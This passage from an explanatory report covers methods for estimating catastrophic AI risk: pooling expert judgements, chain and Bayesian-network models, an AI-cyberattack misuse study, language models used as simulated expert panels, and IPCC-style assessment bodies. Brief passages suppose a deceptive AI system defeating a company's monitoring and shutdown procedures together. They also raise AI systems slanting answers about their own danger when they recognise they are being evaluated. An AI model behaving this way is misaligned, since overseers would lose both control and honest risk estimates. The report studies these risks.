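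The arithmetic mean suits a government that has to act on the result. If it thinks one of the two groups is right and gives each an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both groups are misreading the same evidence in opposite directions. Since nobody knows which description fits, a panel should publish both results. Performance weights can be used with either mean.

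For links that involve quantities, such as how many days a city's food will last, the common mistake is to average the experts' quantiles. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 1 to 3 days and another's is 11 to 13. Averaging the ends gives 6 to 8 days, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their whole distributions, as Cooke's model does, keeps the full range of roughly 1 to 13 days. Colson and Cooke report that statistical accuracy fell below 0.05 in 18 of their 33 studies when quantiles were averaged, but in only one study when whole distributions were averaged with equal weights.

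### Pooling links or pooling chains

Two hypothetical experts judge a chain of three links:

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 4.4% |

Averaging the two experts' estimates for each link and then multiplying the averages gives 4.4%, while multiplying each expert's own estimates and then averaging the two products gives 9.1%. The same choice arises in larger models. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) compares pooling the experts' inputs to one model with building a separate model for each expert and pooling the outputs.

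The two results differ because A is more worried than B about every link. The 4.4% is the average of the products of all eight chains that can be built by taking each link from either A or B, such as A's first link followed by B's other two. It's the right answer if being right about one link makes an expert neither more nor less likely to be right about the others. The 9.1% uses only A's own chain and B's own chain. If all of A's answers come from one view, for example that a very capable AI could defeat any opposition, then A is probably right about all the links or wrong about all of them, and 9.1% is closer to the truth.

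When a different panel judges each link, no expert estimates the whole chain, so the organisers can only pool the judgements link by link. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) sets out a formal version of this approach, in which the group first pools its probabilities for the basic events, then uses them and an estimated correlation to work out the probabilities of combinations. Dietrich and List's earlier survey shows that giving experts different weights for different events can produce inconsistent probabilities. The links avoid this problem because each one is conditional on the links before it, and any set of such probabilities is consistent. Epidemiologists can therefore have all the weight on one link and none on another.

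Organisers can work out how much the missing chains might matter by matching answers across panels. If the numbers above came from six people on three panels, combining the higher answers from each panel into one chain and the lower answers into another would give 9.1%. The other possible combinations would give 5.1%, 2.1% and 1.5%. To narrow that range, organisers could ask every panellist for rough answers to the other panels' questions and use them only to check whether people who worry more about one link also worry more about the others.

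The geometric mean of probabilities avoids the problem, since it gives 1.3% whether the analyst pools links or chains. But it gives the outcome a probability of 1.3% and its opposite 90.5%, which add up to only about 92%. It is also extremely sensitive to low answers. If B lowered her last link from 0.02 to 0.0002, the pooled probability would fall tenfold, to 0.13%, even though A still believed 18%. With the geometric mean of odds, the two probabilities add up to 100%, but the result again depends on whether the analyst pools links (2.0%) or chains (1.5%).

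Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying a group's median probability for the arrival of superintelligence by its median for superintelligence causing extinction can give a substantially different figure from the group's median for both happening. Suppose three people give the two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

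### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

Multiplying links is valid only if each probability takes full account of the earlier links having happened. The questions ask for this, but panellists can easily miss what it implies. Suppose governments have an even chance of being competent or weak in the decade that matters:

| | Competent governments | Weak governments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes a deadly episode | 10% | 50% | 30% |
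| The episode grows before anyone can end it | 10% | 60% | 35% |

A panel that assumes an average government will answer 35% to the second question, and the product will be 10.5%. But a deadly episode is five times as likely under weak governments, so once one has happened, there is an 83% chance governments are weak. The panel should therefore answer 0.83 × 60% + 0.17 × 10%, or about 52%, which makes the product 15.5%. The error grows with each further link that depends on the quality of government.

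A Bayesian network handles this dependence by putting the shared cause into the model. It's a diagram in which each uncertain matter is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table with a probability for every combination of its direct causes. In this example, the quality of government would be a node with arrows to both events, and another arrow would run from the first event to the second. The experts fill in the tables, and software adds up the combinations:

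0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15.5%.

The software calculates how a deadly episode would change the chance that governments are weak, so panellists no longer have to. If such an episode happened, the organisers could enter it as a fact, and the chance of weak governments would rise to 83% throughout the model. Beard and colleagues report that these networks handle dependence and failures with a common cause much better than fault trees do, and that any fault tree can be converted into such a network.

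This approach requires many more questions. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. The results also depend on the starting probabilities. If the chance of weak governments were 20% instead of 50%, the total would drop from 15.5% to 6.8%.

### Missing paths and the number of steps

A network covers only the paths that somebody thought to include. The chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is one minus the chance that none does. Three independent paths at 4% each give 11.5%. If the same event would start all three, the total could be as low as 4%. Treating overlapping paths as independent therefore makes the estimate too high.

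One remedy is to ask the panels how much of the total risk the listed paths cover. If those paths have a combined probability of 2% and the panels think they make up two-thirds of the total risk, the total is 3%. The two-thirds is a guess that nobody can test, so the organisers should also report the 2% separately.

The number of steps can also bias the result, because many people hesitate to write 95%, even for a step that seems nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. If every panel's answer is a tenth below its proper value, the final probability will be 59% of its proper value with five steps and 35% with ten. An organiser could therefore add steps to make the risk look smaller.

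Splitting an outcome into alternative causes tends to have the opposite effect, because each listed cause brings to mind possibilities people would otherwise overlook. This is called unpacking bias, and Beard and colleagues quote two researchers who suspected that it had affected their own survey on existential risk. Organisers can measure both effects by dividing a panel at random and asking one half a single question about a link, while the other half answers two or three questions that cover parts of the same link. If the answers differ by a factor of five, the final estimate is uncertain by at least that much, however closely the panellists agree.

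### The gain-of-function dispute

The best-known dispute over a simple chain is about experiments that made bird-flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, the US government paused funding for such "gain-of-function" research. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the danger with a chain of two links, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and the infection then spreads worldwide. For the first link, they used American records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. For the second, they took a range of 5% to 60% from simple epidemic models.

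Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory in Rotterdam did some of the experiments, used the same chain in his reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He began with the same records but counted only infections with viruses, of which there had been none. He reduced his estimate for the first link by a factor of 10 for sealed cabinets, training and protective equipment, by 65% for vaccination and by 80% for antiviral drugs. He reduced the second by a factor of 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus, by another factor of 100 for quarantine, and by a factor of 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets, not people.

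| Per laboratory per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| The infection spreads worldwide | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 |
| A pandemic starts | 0.01–0.1% | Less than once in 33 billion years | About 40 million |

Most of the gap comes from multiplying the effects of safeguards as if they were independent. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), objected that the recorded infection rate already reflected vaccines and prompt treatment for many of the germs involved, so Fouchier had counted their benefits twice. They also found no data to support some of his factors, and thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times.

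Their most important objection was that several safeguards can fail from a shared cause. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was safe. When that happens, the original laboratory's cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine rules all fail together.

For a rough calculation, suppose that 1 infection in 100 would happen outside the laboratory before any safeguards, an invented figure. Fouchier's safeguards make infections inside the laboratory about 140 times rarer but do nothing about those outside, so more than half of the remaining infections would happen outside. The probability of the second link would then be between 3% and 35%, close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. With Fouchier's other numbers unchanged, the pandemic risk would rise from once in 33 billion years to as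 much as once in 1.2 million years.

Later work was much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a detailed assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific put the risk of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year.

Each side in this dispute chose its own numbers, and Fouchier was defending his own field of research, so this wasn't a structured elicitation. A panel could have asked specialists in laboratory accidents how often several safeguards fail together. On AI, the equivalent mistake would be to multiply the failure rates of a company's monitoring, security team and shutdown procedure as if they were independent, when one deceptive system or one careless manager could make all three fail.

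### Belief and Plausibility

All these methods produce a single probability, which doesn't show how well experts understand the risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends reporting two other numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might have stars too. If asked for a probability, someone might say 1/3, based on the visible sides. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures ignorance about the hidden sides, and seeing them would close it.

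Lohn proposes asking each expert to divide 100% among certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The expert's probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% could therefore mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Plausibility, which is the first number plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

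Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, where the worried group's initial estimate of 25% was 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05%, with the sceptics about 50% certain that there would be no catastrophe and the worried group only 0.15% certain. If so, they disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe. This is only a possibility because nobody asked them, but one extra question would have settled it.

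Combining experts is harder. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and supposes that the rest of their certainty is against it. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule turns the conflict into ignorance. The results also depend on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%:

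| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

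The 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate because both rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence. When there is no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same result as multiplicative pooling from a starting probability of 50%, so it still depends on a starting belief. Answers of 15% and 20% are both below 50%, so they count as evidence against catastrophe. From a starting probability of 1%, the same answers would be strong evidence for catastrophe, and multiplicative pooling would give 81%.

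Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules, some with paradoxical results, is an important shortcoming. Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknown, and they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have more practice with probabilities. But Lohn also says they might be more accurate, because it's sometimes easier to judge how reliable a witness is than whether the testimony is true. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the other 20% isn't evidence that the suspect is innocent.

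Keeping probabilities has other advantages. An analyst can test an expert's probabilities for calibration, but almost no record could contradict a Belief of 5% with a Plausibility of 75%. The ratio of Plausibility to Belief also grows with each link in a chain. Three links that each have a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 90%, based on separate evidence, combine to a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 73%, so the ratio rises from 9 to more than 700. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would still need to choose a number in between, and it would be using that number as a probability.

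Lohn's practical advice is more modest than the theory and easy to use in a panel. He says policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The organisers of an AI panel could use the answers to see where research could help. If a demographer puts link 5 at 1% after studying how isolated populations survive, another year of work may change little. But if she has no idea and chose 1% because it seemed small enough, that year could move her estimate a hundredfold in either direction.

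## A link-by-link estimate in practice: AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers have come closest to building the kind of chain described so far for cybercrime. Attacks happen every day, and police, insurers and security companies keep at least a rough record of what they cost. SaferAI wanted to estimate how much that cost would rise if attackers used AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the question into nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

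### Four factors and a benchmark score

For each scenario, the expected loss in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Its baseline assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI and that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year. If 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage (both figures are invented), the expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 15, the attempts per group to 300, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $600,000, the expected loss would more than quadruple to $216 million a year, even though none of the four factors would have doubled.

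The team also broke down the chance of a successful attack by stage, taking the stages from a standard catalogue of 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. An attack fails if any necessary stage fails, and experts judge each stage assuming the one before it has succeeded.

Baseline figures came from crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from before attackers made much use of AI. A specialist reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Sources can also give widely different values for the same statistic.

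To bring AI into the model, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. One has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. The other has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. Experts then estimated each factor five times, each time supposing that attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

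The answers form a table that matches levels of AI ability to estimates of risk, so when a new AI system comes out, someone can test it and look up the estimate without reconvening the panel. The table also deals with part of the shared-cause problem. An AI system that helps with one stage of an attack probably helps with others, and the table accounts for this by stating the level of ability that each estimate assumes.

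But the table depends on a judgement about how well a puzzle score indicates what criminals could do. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is what phishing mostly requires.

### Where the nine experts disagreed

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds. The ransomware scenario had ten factors (counting stages of the attack separately) and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. This was so demanding that the team put only one of its nine scenarios to human experts.

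The study divided the question into links, but the same nine people judged how much AI would help at each stage, how many criminals it would attract and how much victims would lose. Criminologists might know more about the number of criminals, and insurers about the losses. The study therefore does better on the coverage criterion than a survey asking for one overall number, but its panel still came from a single field.

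The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly arithmetic. If a stage already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can make success at most 1.67 times as likely, but an expert can still estimate that it will multiply the number of attackers by ten. The links in a chain to extinction are all probabilities, but this limit wouldn't reduce disagreement about the last one, because an expert who starts from 0.1% could raise the estimate a thousandfold.

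The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they recognised that their view was unusual. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. This doesn't measure accuracy, since an outlier could be closer to the truth than the group's average.

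Some answers looked like mistakes. The question was how much AI would add to the baseline, but one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. That expert could sincerely believe that the factor doesn't depend on AI, but only a written reason would show this. Lorenz and Fritz, who later analysed the answers, found that the experts had left 13% of the boxes for reasons blank. A simple program could flag both kinds of answer while the expert is still answering. Nobody would have noticed either one if each expert had given only a final total.

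To calculate the total, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Every value in a draw comes from the same expert, so the method pools whole chains of estimates, not individual links, and a worried expert's high answers stay together. The resulting distribution was very lopsided. A minority of very high draws pulled the mean increase in losses above at least three-quarters of the draws.

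### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss. An AI system able to do all the benchmark tasks would increase it further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attacks, and in others it came mainly from attacks being more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The largest estimated increase from the AI of the time was for phishing by amateurs. This is plausible, since language models write fluent, personalized emails. But the benchmarks are least relevant to that scenario, so the estimate depends more on the estimators' general knowledge of AI than on the benchmark scores.

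For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the model calculated that AI would *reduce* the expected loss. The written reasons mention that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction comes from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the team fitted a curve with a lower end, a peak and an upper end, and its mean is

(lower end + 4 × peak + upper end) / 6.

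Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 100 with a peak at 10, which gives a mean of 23.5. If an estimator thinks AI would raise the peak to 12 but gives a narrow range of 5 to 20, the mean falls by almost half, to 12.2, even though the most likely value has risen by a fifth. Murray and colleagues found that narrow ranges of this kind had contributed to both reductions.

They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Another reason to avoid doing so is that the model pushes the estimates up by leaving out any improvement in defences and assuming that attackers can get round whatever safeguards AI companies put in place.

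### Language models in place of experts

In the other eight scenarios, the team estimated AI's effect using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, instead of human experts. They gave the model descriptions of five imagined specialists to play. One human specialist then looked through the answers for implausible ones.

The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 55% lower than the human experts', their total would be 0.45³, or about an eleventh, of the human total. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in fact sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated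 experts'. If the human experts were right, the figures for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (2026) is a more thorough test. They simulated the whole procedure, with five imagined specialists who answered separately, another language model that summarised their answers and reasons without naming anyone, and a further round of estimates. A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three or four months. Their reruns of three human studies took about an hour of computing and cost $179. (Fritz is also one of the authors of SaferAI's study, so the two projects aren't entirely separate.)

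Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated panels on questions with known answers. For three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one published score and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. With the two most advanced models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. Most of the panels' accuracy disappeared when the names of the AI systems and benchmarks were removed, so the estimates had depended on information about the systems. Recall alone didn't explain the accuracy, because on the one benchmark old enough that it could have been in the models' training data, asking for the scores from memory produced errors about three to four times as large.

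This is good evidence that language models can fill a gap in a table of similar cases, but the probability of extinction isn't such a gap. On the largest benchmark, the panels did worst when the hidden system had scored higher than every system they could see, so they had to estimate beyond the range of the evidence. Their stated ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

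An earlier SaferAI study asked two groups of specialists how likely an attacker with AI would be to develop working malware. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from one group's by only 5. There is little reason to expect a simulated panel to agree with human experts more closely than the experts agree with each other.

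In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated panels again matched the human experts well on probabilities but badly on quantities. The table shows the median answers for the most capable level of AI. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without useful AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
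| Nine human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts and Claude Opus 4.1 gave far higher ones, so no standard correction would make simulated panels match human ones. The written reasons didn't explain the gap, since both simulated panels listed the same obstacles to growth, such as police attention and a saturated ransomware market. The Sonnet panel concluded that the number of groups could nearly triple, and the Opus panel that it could rise about eighteenfold.

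### Five personas, one model

A panel is useful because its members know different things and make different mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much their panelists' answers differed. In the first round, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw a summary of the answers, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points, while the second fell only to 4.4. Telling a model that it is a malware analyst or a compliance officer therefore changes its answers less than switching to another company's model.

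The discussion could also make estimates worse, as it did with the misread ransom question mentioned earlier in connection with Delphi. The briefing put the average payment at $550,000 and the share of victims who pay at 30%. The question was meant to be about the size of a payment when a victim pays, but four of the five members of each simulated panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The fifth member of the Claude panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing that the other answers were much lower, it cut its own to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. The corresponding member of the GPT panel kept its answer and explained that the others had probably mixed up two quantities.

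That episode suggests that simulated panels can at least help an organiser find ambiguous questions before human experts spend weeks answering them, whether or not anyone trusts the simulated answers. The check is inexpensive, since running the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost $11.

Lorenz and Fritz's third comparison was with the 2018 panel on ice sheets. For 2050 in a rapidly warming world, both simulated panels gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The human results were public years before the models' training ended, so the match should have been closer if the models had simply repeated them.

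The rerun also showed that it is easy to update a simulated panel with new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz added measurements made after the original study. These showed that the ice sheets had stayed close to their earlier trend for a few years. The GPT-5.1 panel lowered its estimates by 11% to 28%, and its median for 2300 fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. It is unclear whether two to five years of data justify cutting a forecast for 2300 by a fifth, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that they do.

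Organisers could also weight the models by their accuracy, as Cooke does with people. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* uses a gentler formula than Cooke's. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on the calibration questions. If two models score 0.8 and 0.4, they get two-thirds and one-third of the weight.

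On a difficult multiple-choice test, a mixed panel of seven models got 87.8% of answers right with these weights and 83.8% with equal weights, but the best single model got 88.0%. When the researchers combined three real models with five artificial experts, some programmed to be confidently wrong about economics, the weighted panel got 89% of the economics questions right and the equally weighted panel got 67%. Each subject had its own weights, as each link in a chain could. However, all the questions had known answers, and the calibration questions came from the same test as the others.

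### Independent judgement or an echo

The Forecasting Research Institute has already put language models to work on catastrophe itself. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts run weekly, and each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with those of the human experts on its LEAP panel, who had answered a similar question in May and June:

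| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity by | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models also made forecasts for a scenario in which AI advances faster than expected over the next six months, reaching a capability score that each model gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. In that scenario, their estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

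The institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That record is impressive, but it covers only questions whose answers become known, so the doubts about whether forecasting skill carries over to extinction apply equally to AI and human forecasters.

The models may also add nothing to what people have already published. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones.

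Anyone who took the 241 models for 241 experts would think the matter nearly settled. But agreement is only strong evidence if the panellists' errors are independent. If the errors of every two panellists have a correlation of r, then n panellists are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two, and adding thousands more would never take the figure above two. Nine human experts with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about three and a half. Both correlations are invented, since nobody has measured them for extinction, but models that learned from much the same text surely share many errors.

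Kauk thinks the answers probably aren't independent judgements. Although the explanations were short, 18% of them referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, and 10% is the median that researchers gave when the AI Impacts survey asked specifically about loss of control. That may be a coincidence, because 10% is also a popular round number.

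Copying published forecasts can't explain all of the models' estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and AIRO's models gave probabilities for 2050 and 2100 two to three times those of the LEAP experts, even though these models could look up published forecasts. But a model's estimate can differ from the published figures without drawing on any information the forecasters lacked. The difference may come from weighting the same arguments differently, or from training that made the model more inclined to express worry.

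Kauk suggests checking whether models trained without the published estimates still give similar ones. A cheaper test would be to give language models and human experts calibration questions on AI, epidemics and government, and compare the direction of their errors. If both tend to be wrong in the same direction, the models add little. If their errors differ, the models are worth including even when they are somewhat less accurate than the experts, because the errors will partly cancel out.

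A more troubling possibility, raised at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026, is that AI systems might slant their answers about how dangerous they are as they become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated. Averaging wouldn't remove a slant that all the models shared, so a panel meant to warn about deceptive AI would depend on that AI's honesty. Policymakers may also distrust machine estimates even when they are accurate. The workshop's participants were still keen to test the method because suitable human experts are scarce.

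### From cybercrime to extinction

Murray and colleagues designed their method for biological weapons and loss of control as well as cybercrime, but not for slow, diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Extending it to extinction would mean giving up two things the cyber models depend on.

One difference is that experts in the ransomware scenario start from a baseline of 10 groups and 200 attempts and judge how much AI would change those numbers. For a kind of attack that has never happened, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Experts therefore have to estimate the absolute numbers, which Murray and colleagues recognise as a different and harder problem.

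Biological risk lies in between. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If those rates stayed constant until 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic by then would be about 20% and 67%, respectively. The fivefold increase resembles SaferAI's estimates, but here the 0.3% baseline is also a forecast.

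Estimates of catastrophe risk also lack a check on the total. If a cyber model implies that AI will increase losses tenfold and losses hardly change, its makers know that something is wrong. Even rough loss data rule out many combinations of factors. Without such data, errors in the factors multiply unchecked. Suppose 20 groups each try to wipe out humanity once every ten years, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The risk by 2100 would be about 0.15%. If each of those three numbers could be ten times too high or too low, the risk could be anywhere from 0.00015% to 77%.

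A model of AI catastrophe is hard to check because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it is meant to help prevent the events that would test it. Insurers, by contrast, can check a model of flood risk against floods. Adding detail doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, since a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated and a model with ten factors has 45. The workshop's participants therefore doubted that extra complexity was worthwhile when there is little evidence. They also saw the heavy use of experts as partly a substitute for realistic tests of AI systems.

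The most promising remedy they discussed is to test parts of a risk model. In a randomised trial, researchers could give one group of novices access to an AI system, withhold it from another, and compare how well they do at a safe version of a dangerous task. If a panel had estimated that AI would double the novices' success rate and the trial found no effect, the panel would need to revise that estimate, regardless of the other links in the chain. Analysts can also vary each factor to see which ones most affect the result, and build several models on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the risk but all rank the same safeguard first, a government can act on that ranking.

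Participants also wanted a record of the assumptions behind each number, so that a new AI system or a failed assumption would trigger a revision before the next scheduled review. This may be the most useful practice to borrow from the cyber models when estimating the probability of extinction. A trial could overturn an estimate for the first or second link within months. The fifth link can't be tested that way, but researchers can still check the assumptions behind its estimate. For example, if a demographer's 1% assumes that remote islands could feed themselves without imported fuel, agricultural researchers can find out whether that is true.

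## Assessment bodies modelled on the IPCC

When governments want to know what scientists think about a disputed subject, they often ask a standing body to review the research. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. Its authors read published research, judge how strong the evidence is, and report back every few years, but the IPCC does no research of its own.

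Two newer bodies do similar work on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel in 2025. Neither gives a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, although both publish experts' forecasts on other questions.

### From author team to government approval

Governments first agree on the outline of an IPCC report. They and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among the nominees. The physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, published in August 2021, had 234 authors and review editors from 66 countries. Other volumes drew on ecologists, agronomists, engineers and economists.

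Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the answers. The 2021 volume received 78,007 comments and cites more than 14,000 publications.

Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but delegates can still remove true statements. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments thought might be used against them in climate negotiations, though the material stayed in the underlying chapters. Governments therefore have little power over the scientific findings but considerable influence over which ones busy ministers read. Approving each sentence also makes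 it harder for governments to disown the summary later.

### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales. One gives fixed meanings to words for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

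The other scale measures confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far the studies and experts agree. A fair coin and a bent coin that nobody has tossed might both be given a 50% chance of heads, but only the estimate for the fair coin would have high confidence. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high.

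Chapter teams usually settle on these terms by discussing the literature. Nobody tests the authors on calibration questions or publishes each author's probability. In the IPCC's 2010 guidance to authors, Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a judgement before the discussion starts. Delphi panels also begin this way, but the IPCC does not require it.

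The IPCC's likelihood scale would work badly for extinction. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%, so it would include both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI and an estimate a thousand times smaller. A minister might reasonably ignore an exceptionally unlikely flood but should not ignore a 0.38% chance that everyone dies.

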